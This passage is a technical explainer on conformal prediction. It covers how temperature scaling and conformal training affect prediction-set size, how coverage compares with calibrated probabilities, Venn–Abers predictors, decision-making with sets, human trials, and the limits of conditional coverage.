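| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |

Coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the target throughout. The sets built with the first score hardly changed in size, but the adaptive sets grew by more than half on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, about a third of the photographs got larger sets and only a small minority got smaller ones, so a few extreme cases do not explain the growth. The result suggests that temperature scaling caused part of the excess size in the earlier ImageNet experiment, where the APS sets for the same type of network had 10.4 labels.

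Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same pattern with other ways of improving the probabilities. They measured the *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-100, all six methods they tested reduced this error, from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%, but enlarged the APS sets from 4.9 labels to between 6.7 and 12.5. The two methods that alter the training itself gave the largest sets. They found no clear pattern when the score was one minus the probability.

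Dabah and Tirer's explanation is that a higher temperature lowers the APS threshold but lowers most photographs' running totals even more. The photographs that determine the threshold are usually hard ones whose probabilities are already spread out. Suppose one of them has the five probabilities in the fox example and its correct label is the cat, so the threshold is 0.92. An easier photograph has probabilities of 90%, 4%, 2%, 2% and 2%, and its set contains only the top label. A temperature of 2 changes the hard photograph's probabilities to about 35%, 27%, 17%, 11% and 9%, and the threshold falls to 0.80. The easier photograph's probabilities become about 60%, 13%, 9%, 9% and 9%. Its top two labels now total 0.73, which is below the threshold, so its set contains both.

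This is only a tendency. Dabah and Tirer's mathematical argument covers small changes around a hard case. Xi and colleagues prove that a lower temperature reduces an upper bound on the average set size, which does not prove that the sets shrink. In their experiments, extremely low temperatures made the sets larger again, because the computer rounded small probabilities to zero. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) describes an opposite trend during ordinary training. Once accuracy had levelled off, the network kept becoming more certain and its sets became larger. The two findings may be compatible, because further training can reorder the labels, whereas a change of temperature cannot.

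These experiments also do not show that accurate probabilities are bad for prediction sets. Temperature scaling improves only the confidence in the top label and adds no information about which other labels are plausible. Other adjustments may do better. *JUCAL* (2026), which adjusts separately for randomness in the outcomes and for limited knowledge of the right model, reports sets at least as small overall as those of its competitors on text and image classification. But it reuses validation data instead of a fresh calibration set, so the rank argument does not guarantee its coverage.

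The larger sets also made coverage more even across classes. Dabah and Tirer measured the average gap between actual coverage and 90% in the 5% of classes where it was largest. For APS with ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, this gap fell from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points after temperature scaling. They suggest using one temperature for the probabilities shown to the user and another for the sets, with the second chosen according to whether small sets or even coverage matters more.

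When small sets are the priority, Xi and colleagues propose choosing the second temperature that minimises the average squared difference between the threshold and the correct label's score on held-out examples. Across six ImageNet networks, this reduced the average APS set from about 11 labels to 5 at 90% coverage. The chosen temperatures were between 0.5 and 0.8, which sharpens the probabilities, whereas correcting overconfidence requires flattening them. The method also reduced the average APS set from 3.2 labels to 2.2 when GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, sorted encyclopedia texts into topics.

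### Training the network for small sets

A temperature can only rescale what the network has learned. Ordinary training minimises log loss, which does not depend directly on the size of the sets. In *Training conformal predictors*, Colombo and Vovk (2020) instead trained a model to minimise the sum of the p-values of the wrong labels, a measure of set quality. The model had a single adjustable parameter and distinguished two kinds of handwritten digits. It performed better as a conformal predictor than a model trained to minimise prediction errors.

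*Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to neural networks with a method called *conformal training*. The method splits each small batch of training examples in half, computes a threshold from the first half and uses it to form prediction sets for the second. It then adjusts the network's weights to make those sets smaller.

Gradient descent cannot do this directly, because a label is either in the set or out of it, and a slight change to the weights usually makes no difference. Stutz and colleagues therefore give each label a degree of membership between 0 and 1. In terms of nonconformity scores, it is

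1 / (1 + exp(−(threshold − score)/T)),

where T controls how gradual the transition is. A label whose score equals the threshold counts as half a label. One whose score is 0.1 below the threshold counts as 0.73 of a label if T is 0.1, and as almost a whole label if T is 0.01. A smooth approximation to sorting makes the threshold respond gradually as well. The penalty for each example is the sum of the memberships minus one, or zero if that is negative, so a set with a single label costs nothing. An optional second term penalises sets that leave out the correct label.

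These thresholds are computed from training examples using smooth approximations, so they don't guarantee coverage on new cases. After training, the user discards them and runs the ordinary split procedure on fresh calibration data, which restores the guarantee.

Stutz and colleagues compared this with ordinary training at 99% coverage, averaging over ten trained networks and ten splits of the data. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes.

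| Data | Score used after training | Ordinary training | Conformal training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | One minus the probability | 2.05 | 1.67 | −18.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | APS | 2.36 | 1.72 | −27.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | One minus the probability | 10.63 | 10.44 | −1.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | APS | 16.62 | 12.73 | −23.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the choice of score affected the size of the sets more than the choice of training did. Even with conformal training, APS produced larger sets than the score of one minus the probability did with ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues suggest that conformal training reduced set size only slightly on this dataset because they retrained only the last layer, using features from an ordinarily trained network.

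Training whole networks from scratch with this method could make the top label right 2–6% less often than ordinary training, even though the sets were smaller. A user who needs both a single best answer and a small set may have to compromise. The method also needs large batches. Training did not converge with batches of 100 handwritten digits. The method sets its threshold on half of each batch, which here is only 50 examples, and a 99% threshold needs at least 99.

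Conformal training can also control which labels appear together. In one experiment, Stutz and colleagues penalised sets that mixed human-made and natural things. The share of human-made objects whose sets included a natural label fell from 40% to 16%, but the average set grew from fewer than 11 labels to 16.5.

Later work has concentrated on the noise in a threshold computed from half a batch. *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction* (2024) shows that the original method needs many examples to estimate how a change in the weights would move the threshold, and proposes a different estimator. *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) learns the threshold alongside the network instead of recomputing it for each batch. Its error bound shrinks as 1/√n for n training examples, whereas the bound for earlier methods depends on the batch size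 and does not improve with more training data. In the paper's experiments, the sets were 20% smaller than those of the best earlier conformal-training method.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) does not use the smooth memberships. In the log loss, it gives more weight to examples whose correct label ranks poorly, and it proves that, under certain conditions, the average rank of the correct label limits the average size of the sets. It reports sets 21% smaller on average than those from existing conformal-training methods. The two percentages come from different comparisons, so they do not show which method is better. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) keeps the classification loss and starts from a penalty that applies only to sets above a chosen size. All of these methods require access to the network's training, but a user who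 receives only its outputs can still choose the score and the temperature.

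## Prediction sets compared with calibrated probabilities

The user fixes the error level of a prediction set, and the set's size varies from one input to the next, whereas a calibrated model always gives a single answer with a probability that varies. Coverage is one condition on the average over all inputs, but calibration is a separate condition for each probability the model outputs.

### Why neither guarantee implies the other

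Suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss and nothing in the input helps predict it. A model that always gives heads a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated. A procedure with 90% coverage could return both outcomes 80% of the time and one outcome, picked at random, the other 20%. The sets with both outcomes are always right and the single ones are right half the time, so the coverage is 80% + 10% = 90%. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, point out that no valid procedure could return both outcomes less than 80% of the time. Someone who saw a single outcome and took it to be 90% certain would be badly overconfident. The coverage would be the same if the model gave heads a 99% probability every time, so valid sets are not evidence that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

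Calibrated confidence in the top answer doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 36%, 2% and 2% to the options in every four-option question. Its top answer is right 60% of the time, but when it is wrong, the other three options are equally likely to be correct. The model gives the top two options a total probability of 96%, but a set containing them includes the correct answer only 73% of the time.

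If the whole list of probabilities were calibrated, then among all questions with the same four probabilities, each option would be correct with a frequency equal to its probability. Adding options to the prediction set until their probabilities totaled at least 90% would then give at least 90% coverage. But this kind of calibration is a much stronger condition than calibrated confidence in the top answer, and it is harder to check.

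### Whether probabilities can have a distribution-free guarantee

The conformal guarantee holds for every distribution of the data. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas asked whether corrected probabilities could have a similar guarantee for yes/no outcomes. Exact calibration cannot be achieved with finite data, so they require only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the stated probability is within a margin ε of the true frequency.

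A stated probability with a margin of error is closely related to a *confidence interval*, a range that contains the true frequency with a chosen probability. If a stated probability of 72% is within 5 points of the true frequency, then 67–77% is a confidence interval. Conversely, the midpoint of an interval 10 points wide is within 5 points of any frequency inside it. A prediction set contains outcomes rather than frequencies. For a fair coin toss, the best confidence interval is the single value 50%, but the prediction set usually has to contain both heads and tails.

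Intervals for the true frequency can be unavoidably wide when the model's score varies continuously, so that no two inputs have exactly the same score. Every outcome could be a coin toss, in which case the true frequency at each score is 0.5. Or each score could have a fixed outcome, with the yeses and nos scattered haphazardly, in which case the true frequency at each score is either 0 or 1. The held-out examples look the same in both cases because each score occurs only once. An interval that is valid for every distribution must usually contain the actual outcome, 0 or 1, in the second case, and therefore in the first case too, so it can't be a narrow range around 0.5. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, the average width of such intervals is at least 0.5 − δ, or 0.4 at 90% confidence, however many examples the user collects.

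This rules out a distribution-free guarantee for Platt scaling and temperature scaling, because both always turn different scores into different probabilities and so leave each score in a group of its own. They may still work well on real data, where inputs with similar scores tend to have similar frequencies. But that similarity is an assumption about the distribution, and the theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary for a guarantee.

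Grouping the scores avoids the problem. Gupta and colleagues show that every perfectly calibrated predictor divides the inputs into groups and assigns each group its true frequency. At one extreme, all inputs are in the same group, as with the model that assigned 60% to every quiz answer. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) similarly shows that any procedure for predicting distributions of numerical outcomes must sort its data into bins if it meets a strong form of calibration on that data.

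### The error bound for binned probabilities

*Histogram binning* divides the range of scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of positive outcomes in its bin. Suppose 1,000 held-out questions had a score above 0.9 and the model answered 720 of them correctly. A new question with a score above 0.9 then gets a probability of 72%.

If the user fixes the bins before looking at these examples, and the examples are independent draws from one source, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the error. For a bin with N examples, an observed share p̂ and a true frequency p,

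P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

With B bins of N examples each, the probability that at least one of them has an error of t or more is at most B times as large. Setting 2B exp(−2Nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2B/δ) / (2N) ).

For ten bins of 1,000 examples each and 95% confidence, t = √(ln 400 / 2,000), or about 0.055. The true frequency for the questions above 0.9 is therefore between 66.5% and 77.5%, and the same margin holds for the other nine bins at the same time. The bound doesn't depend on the model or the distribution.

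The table shows how the margin changes when the user divides 10,000 examples into more or fewer bins.

| Bins | Examples per bin | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.20 |

A single bin gives the most accurate probability, but every question gets the same one. Increasing the number of bins to a hundred distinguishes finely between questions, but the probabilities may then be off by 20 percentage points.

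Gupta and colleagues use an inequality that also accounts for how much the outcomes vary within a bin. For ten bins of 1,000 examples each, its margin is about 0.035 if 2% of the outcomes are positive and 0.076 if half are. They also consider bins with roughly equal numbers of examples, because some bins of equal width can be nearly empty. The user then needs one part of the held-out data to place the bin boundaries and another to count the outcomes.

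### Venn–Abers predictors

Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, give each new case two probabilities instead of one. The simplest version ignores the input. Suppose 6 of 9 past outcomes were positive. Counting the new case as negative makes the share of positives 6 out of 10, and counting it as positive makes it 7 out of 10, so the prediction is the pair 60% and 70%.

One probability in the pair, the one that matches the true outcome, is perfectly calibrated. Suppose seven of ten cases are positive and the new case is one of the ten, chosen at random. If it is positive, six of the other nine are positive, the pair is 60% and 70%, and the number for a positive outcome is 70%. If it is negative, seven of the other nine are positive, the pair is 70% and 80%, and the number for a negative outcome is again 70%. The matching number is 70% either way, and the new case is positive 70%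 of the time. But the user would have to know the outcome to pick that number, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the two numbers are close together.

Venn–Abers predictors apply this idea to groups of cases with similar scores. They form the groups by *isotonic regression*, which fits probabilities that never decrease as the score rises. Where the outcomes are out of order, it merges neighbouring cases and gives them all their average. Suppose six cases have these scores and outcomes:

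0.2 (no), 0.3 (no), 0.5 (yes), 0.6 (no), 0.7 (yes), 0.8 (yes)

A new case has a score of 0.65. If it counts as a no, it is grouped with the cases at 0.5 and 0.6, and one of the three is a yes, so the lower probability is 33%. If it counts as a yes, it is grouped with the cases at 0.7 and 0.8, and the upper probability is 100%. With only six examples, the range between the two probabilities is wide.

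The original method retrains the model for each of the two possible outcomes. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduces faster versions, one of which keeps the model fixed and uses a separate calibration set. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to numerical outcomes and reports that the range of probabilities narrows quickly as the calibration set grows. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to general loss functions.

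To compare the method with others, Vovk and Petej merged each pair into one probability. They tested the methods on nine data sets with six kinds of classifier, and a simplified version of their method had the best log loss on seven of the nine. They still advise users to keep both numbers, because the gap between them indicates how uncertain the probability is.

### Choosing an action

Calibrated probabilities are the natural output for a user who wants the best average result. The user can treat the probabilities as true and choose the action with the highest expected benefit, and no other rule based on the same probabilities does better on average. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that prediction sets play the same role for a user who wants to avoid bad results.

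Their main example is a doctor reading a chest X-ray. The table shows the value they assign to each action for each condition. The probabilities are invented for illustration. The last two rows are also illustrative and follow from those probabilities and a prediction set containing "normal" and "COVID-19".

| Condition | Probability | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
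| Normal | 80% | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 15% | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Pneumonia | 3% | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Lung opacity | 2% | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| *Expected value* | | *8.0* | *2.4* | *3.3* | *4.8* |
| *Worst value in the set* | | *0* | *2* | *2* | *4* |

Taking no action has the highest expected value, but it leaves a 15% chance of sending home a patient with COVID-19. Under the *max-min rule*, the doctor instead chooses the action whose worst outcome across the conditions in the set is best, which here is ordering more tests. If the sets have 90% coverage, the result is at least as good as that worst outcome for at least 90% of patients.

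Kiyani and colleagues measure success by *value at risk*, the level of benefit that the user reaches with probability at least 1 − α. They prove that if the user knows only the set and its coverage, the max-min rule is the best choice against the least favourable distribution. They also prove that a user who knew the full distribution could do no better than apply the max-min rule to a suitably designed set. The design depends on the values in the table, so the best set may not be the smallest. Their method, RAC, builds the prediction sets from these values and the model's probabilities, and uses a calibration set to guarantee coverage.

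These theorems show that prediction sets are enough for a cautious user, but not that the user needs sets rather than probabilities. A doctor with calibrated probabilities for all four conditions could work out the value at risk from them. The practical advantage of sets is that their coverage is guaranteed with limited data, while calibrating a whole list of probabilities is much harder.

Value at risk also does not reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. If COVID-19 had a probability of 8%, a 90% set might contain only "normal", and the max-min rule would recommend no action. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead considers how to minimise expected loss under the least favourable distribution consistent with the coverage.

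Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays. Maximising expected value with recalibrated probabilities gave the highest average value, but it meant taking no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. RAC with α = 0.02 reduced this to below 10%, and average value fell by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations with α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that users disliked, and average value fell by 15%.

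The theory doesn't guarantee the improvement for COVID-19 patients, because coverage is an average over all patients. Kiyani and colleagues left guarantees for each true condition and each chosen action to future work. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses guarantees for each chosen action.

### Experiments with people

People may not follow a max-min rule or any other fixed rule. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't fully define how best to use a prediction set. The benefit depends heavily on the reader's own knowledge. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers an expert who recognises the correct label whenever it is in the set and, at the other extreme, someone who picks a label from the set at random. With 90% coverage and three labels in every set, the expert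 would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 paid participants. The researchers assigned each person to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a conformal set built with RAPS. The researchers chose the error level so that the conformal sets had about the same coverage as the top-three sets, and told participants what that coverage was.

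On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given the top three labels. In the table, the effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation across participants. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of set were equally helpful.

| Task | Model's top label correct | Average size of conformal sets | Effect size | p-value |
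|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 0.0008 |

On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three labels. Compared with no help, conformal sets had larger effects, between 0.8 and 1.0. They did not consistently make people faster.

The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single label. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues raised the RAPS temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, which increased the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, but with 50 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance.

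On the emotion and name tasks, however, the model's top label alone was right more often than the people who saw the sets, so someone who wanted only accuracy would have done better to accept the model's answer. The trial also doesn't show whether sets are better than probabilities, because no group saw probabilities.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did make that comparison, with 600 participants and less favourable results. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs under one of four conditions: no help, the top label and its probability, the top ten labels and their probabilities, or a RAPS set with 95% target coverage. Four of the photographs were ordinary, and the other twelve were heavily distorted with blur, snow or frost.

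On the ordinary photographs, people with prediction sets were no more accurate than people who saw labels with probabilities, and in some cases less accurate. The network's probabilities were well calibrated for these photographs, and its top ten labels included the correct one 97.9% of the time. The sets could also be unwieldy, since there were 1,000 possible labels and about 5% of the sets for these photographs had more than 100.

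On the distorted photographs, where the network's probabilities were much less reliable, people did better with prediction sets, especially small ones. But the calibration set contained only ordinary photographs, so the coverage guarantee did not apply to the distorted ones. Zhang and colleagues report that coverage was still good because the sets became much larger.

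## Average coverage and coverage for a particular kind of question

Suppose that 80% of the questions a model receives are easy and 20% are hard. Its prediction sets contain the correct answer for 97.5% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. The overall coverage is

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 78% + 12% = 90%,

so the procedure meets a 90% target exactly. But someone who asks a hard question gets a set that misses the correct answer four times in ten.

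This can happen because split conformal prediction applies the same threshold to every question. With 1,000 calibration questions, about 100 correct answers have scores above the threshold. In this example, about 20 of them belong to easy questions and 80 to hard ones. A larger calibration set would only give a more accurate estimate of the same threshold.

Conformal prediction guarantees *marginal coverage*, which is coverage averaged over all inputs and all draws of the calibration set. *Conditional coverage* is the coverage for a given input or group of inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a method can meet a marginal guarantee while covering one group too rarely and another more often than necessary. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a 95% interval for the effect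 of a drug on blood pressure. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% coverage, if these patients make up no more than 5% of the total. In general, a group that makes up a share δ of cases can have a miss rate as high as α/δ. With a 90% target, coverage could be as low as 50% in a group containing a fifth of the questions.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

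Ideally, the guarantee would hold separately for each input:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for essentially every x.

A useless method can satisfy this condition by returning every possible answer 90% of the time, at random, and an empty set otherwise. Every question, easy or hard, then has 90% coverage. With four listed answers, the sets contain 3.6 answers on average, the same as with the random scores earlier.

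Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can guarantee meaningfully more than average coverage without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate the result for numerical answers. If a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at essentially every input, whatever the distribution, then its prediction sets have infinite average length at essentially every input whose exact value has zero probability of occurring.

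The proof works because the user has no data close enough to such an input. If a small region around the input contains one case in a million, the chance that at least one of 1,000 labelled examples falls in it is at most 0.1%. A second distribution could differ from the real one only inside the region, where the correct answer is always some number y, however implausible. At least 99.9% of the time, the user cannot tell from the examples which distribution produced them. Under the second distribution, the prediction set must contain y at least 90% of the time, so under the real one it must contain y at least 89.9% of the time. A smaller region brings this figure as close to 90% as we like, and y could be any number. Every number is therefore in the set with probability at least 90%, which makes the average length infinite.

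By the same argument, when there are four listed answers, each has at least a 90% chance of being in the set, so the average set size is at least 3.6, a minimum that the useless method already achieves.

The argument fails if the exact input has positive probability, because any region around it is then at least as probable as the input itself. For example, a form with three yes/no fields has only eight possible inputs, so in a large data set each common input occurs many times and the user can compute a separate threshold for it. Long free-text questions and photographs rarely recur exactly. Even if a particular question has a tiny positive probability, the argument gives nearly the same result when the labelled data are unlikely to contain that question.

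### Why covering every large group is also too much to ask

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to run ordinary conformal prediction at error level αδ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this means 98% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in a single group containing a fifth of the cases, that group's miss rate would be at most 10%.

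The drawback is wider intervals. The table shows how much wider they become if the errors follow the same normal distribution at every input and the user wants 90% coverage in each group.

| Smallest group protected | Overall coverage required | Interval length relative to ordinary 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 90% | 1.00 |
| 20% of cases | 98% | 1.41 |
| 5% of cases | 99.5% | 1.71 |
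| 1% of cases | 99.9% | 2.00 |

Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this crude one, again assuming that no single input has positive probability. Let L(1 − α) be the shortest average length that intervals with 1 − α coverage could have if the user knew the distribution. Any method that protects every group of share δ must have an average length of at least

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

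for the value of c between 0 and 1 that makes this expression smallest. Setting c = 1 gives L(1 − αδ), the best length possible with the crude method. Smaller values of c correspond to returning an empty set some of the time and wider intervals the rest of the time. In the normal example, the lower limit is within 1% of the lengths in the table.

The requirement is so demanding because "every group" includes groups that no user would think of. One example is the group of cases whose correct answer is in the top or bottom 10% of answers for their input. These cases are defined by their answers, but if no input occurs twice in a pool of cases, a list of their inputs picks out the same cases. A method that covers every large group of inputs 90% of the time must therefore cover these extreme cases 90% of the time too, which requires wide intervals.

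### A separate threshold for each group

Meaningful guarantees are possible if the user names the groups in advance. The simplest method, called *Mondrian conformal prediction*, sorts the calibration examples into groups that do not overlap and runs the split procedure within each. The rank argument still works because the calibration examples in a group are exchangeable with a new case from that group. In the example of easy and hard questions, this would lower the threshold for easy questions and raise it for hard ones. Easy questions would get smaller sets and hard ones larger sets, and both would have about 90% coverage.

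Each group needs enough examples. Suppose a user divides 1,000 calibration questions equally among 50 topics. With 20 questions per topic, average coverage still meets the target, but coverage for a particular topic has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. It also has a 7% chance of being below 80%, so we should expect three or four topics to have coverage that low.

The groups can also depend on the correct answer. For a chest X-ray, the method would compare the score of each condition, such as COVID-19, with a threshold computed only from patients who had that condition. This guarantees coverage for each true condition, which marginal coverage did not provide in Kiyani and colleagues' study.

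Groups often overlap, since a question can be both about law and in French. Barber and colleagues compute a slightly raised threshold for each group and give every input the highest threshold among the groups it belongs to. If the threshold is 0.8 for legal questions and 0.9 for French ones, a French legal question gets 0.9. Both groups then have at least 90% coverage, but legal questions may have higher coverage and larger sets than necessary. Finding the highest threshold can also take too much computation if there are very many groups.

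### A threshold that varies with the input

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups with less waste. They start from the condition

E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and f gives each input a weight. If f is 1 for every input, the condition says that marginal coverage is exactly 1 − α. If f is 1 for inputs in a group G and 0 for all others, it says the same about coverage in G. In the opening example, the average is zero when f is 1 for every question. When f is 1 only for hard questions, the average is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.06, so the condition fails.

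If the condition held for every possible f, coverage would be exactly 1 − α at essentially every input, which the theorems rule out. The user therefore chooses d functions φ₁, …, φ_d, and Gibbs and colleagues require the condition only for their weighted sums,

f(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x).

The threshold is now a function g(x) of the same form, rather than a single number. Quantile regression fits g by minimising the pinball loss described earlier. Here ℓ(g, S) is that loss at the 1 − α quantile, with g as the estimate and the score S as the outcome.

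The fit should include the score of the new case, which the user does not know, so the method tries each candidate answer in turn:

1. Compute the score S = s(x, y) of the candidate y for the new input x.
2. Find the function g_S that minimises ℓ(g(X₁), S₁) + … + ℓ(g(Xₙ), Sₙ) + ℓ(g(x), S).
3. Keep y in the prediction set if S ≤ g_S(x).

If g can only be a constant, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Gibbs and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids refitting g for every candidate.

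To see why the method works, suppose the candidate is the correct answer. At the minimum, adding a small multiple of any allowed f to g does not change the total loss to first order. Setting this slope to zero gives

f(X₁)(1{S₁ ≤ g(X₁)} − (1 − α)) + … + f(x)(1{S ≤ g(x)} − (1 − α)) = 0.

The sum has n + 1 terms, one for each calibration example and one for the new case. The fit treats all these cases alike, so by exchangeability every term has the same expected value, which must be zero. This is the condition we wanted for the new case.

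This derivation assumes that g does not pass exactly through any score, where the slope would be undefined. In practice it passes through a few, which makes coverage slightly higher than the target. With m groups and scores that have a continuous distribution, Gibbs and colleagues prove that, for every group G,

When conformal prediction is calibrated to give coverage for each of m groups of questions, using n calibration examples, its coverage for a group G satisfies 1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1) · P(X ∈ G)). Here X is the question, Y is the correct answer, C(X) is the set of predicted answers, and α is the target error rate.

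With 1,000 calibration questions and a 90% target, coverage for the hard questions in the opening example would be between 90% and 91%. If there were ten groups and one contained only 5% of the questions, the upper limit for that group would be above 100%, so it wouldn't constrain coverage. With 10,000 calibration questions, that limit falls to 92%. A randomised version of the method gives coverage of exactly 1 − α.

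When a question belongs to several groups, the regression adds their coefficients. If the threshold is 0.6 for all questions, plus 0.2 for legal ones and 0.1 for French ones, a French legal question has a threshold of 0.9. With many attributes, this needs far less data than setting a separate threshold for each combination. Ten yes/no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 calibration questions would average about one per combination, while the regression has only 11 coefficients to fit. However, the guarantee holds for legal questions and for French questions but not for French legal questions, unless the user adds them as a group.

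Ordinary quantile regression, which Jung and colleagues studied for this purpose in 2023, leaves out the new case's score. In Gibbs and colleagues' simulations, its coverage fell noticeably below the target when there were 10 or 20 calibration examples per coefficient, while their own method's coverage stayed close to the target. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) simulated four overlapping groups, with a coefficient for each combination of memberships. Gibbs and colleagues' method and a new one both had accurate coverage in every group, and split conformal prediction did worse. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends coverage guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on both the input and the correct answer.

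Besides describing groups, the functions can give some inputs gradually more weight than others, which protects coverage when the mix of questions shifts in the same way. But if there are more functions than calibration examples, g can fit every score exactly, including that of any candidate answer, and the method returns every possible answer. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps g smooth when the class of functions is very flexible. Coverage is then no longer exact, but the method can estimate how far it will be from the target.

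### Comparison with multicalibration

Computer scientists have developed similar conditions for probabilities. A model that outputs the probability p(x) of a yes/no outcome Y is *multi-accurate* if E[f(X)(Y − p(X))] = 0 for every f in a chosen class. When the functions f are group indicators, the average stated probability in each group equals the frequency of positive outcomes there. Gibbs and colleagues describe their condition as a multi-accuracy objective. It replaces the outcome with coverage and p(x) with the fixed rate 1 − α.

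*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is stronger than multi-accuracy. Within each group, it requires the frequency of correct answers to match at every stated probability as well as on average. Suppose a model attaches 90% to half its answers to French questions and 50% to the other half, but is right 70% of the time in both halves. It is multi-accurate for French questions but not multicalibrated. Group coverage is also an average, so the sets for French questions could contain the correct answer 90% of the time overall but less often when they contain only one answer.

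Both approaches guarantee coverage only for the groups in the chosen class. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) treats coverage for every possible group as an extreme case that no useful distribution-free method can achieve, and focuses on restricted collections of groups.

### Whether average coverage helps a decision-maker

Jessica Hullman (2024), in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, summarises and replies to criticisms of conformal prediction that the computer scientist Ben Recht made in a series of blog posts in early 2024. Recht argues that marginal coverage is often of little use because a decision-maker wants to know about the case at hand. He also complains that researchers care too much about guarantees and too little about whether the sets are useful, since a method can have 95% coverage with only two calibration examples. By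 the formula for the split method, those sets would have to contain every possible answer.

Hullman accepts these limitations but points out that the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval also describes the method and not the particular interval. Calibrated probabilities are averages too, over all the cases that get the same probability. The impossibility theorem applies to every distribution-free method, so a guarantee for each individual case requires assumptions about the distribution. Marginal coverage is more informative for some decisions than for others. An average over all patients can help a hospital decide whether to use a diagnostic tool for all of them, but it tells a particular patient much less.

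Recht's other main argument is that coverage hardly matters if people can correct a bad decision later, because a single best prediction followed by corrections is enough for nearly optimal decisions. Hullman replies with the example of a doctor using a neural network to diagnose skin conditions. The doctor can change the treatment later, but a set of possible diagnoses may remind a hurried doctor of a condition they would have overlooked, though it could also distract them with conditions that do not apply. In the comments on her post, the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that uncertainty matters much more when someone has to make one big decision with little chance to adapt. In his example, a candidate has a predicted vote share of 49% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The single best prediction is a loss, but the candidate has a 37% chance of winning if the errors are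 normally distributed.

In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, John Cherian, a co-author of Gibbs and Candès, responds to a different part of the criticism, that the guarantee averages over calibration sets. He suggests thinking of the conformal correction as a way to remove bias from an estimated quantile. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, the correction adds only 1 percentage point to average coverage, which is a third of the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets. Cherian therefore considers the guarantee most valuable for high coverage targets and small calibration sets. In his view, most of the practical value of split conformal prediction comes from a good score and from measuring errors on held-out data.

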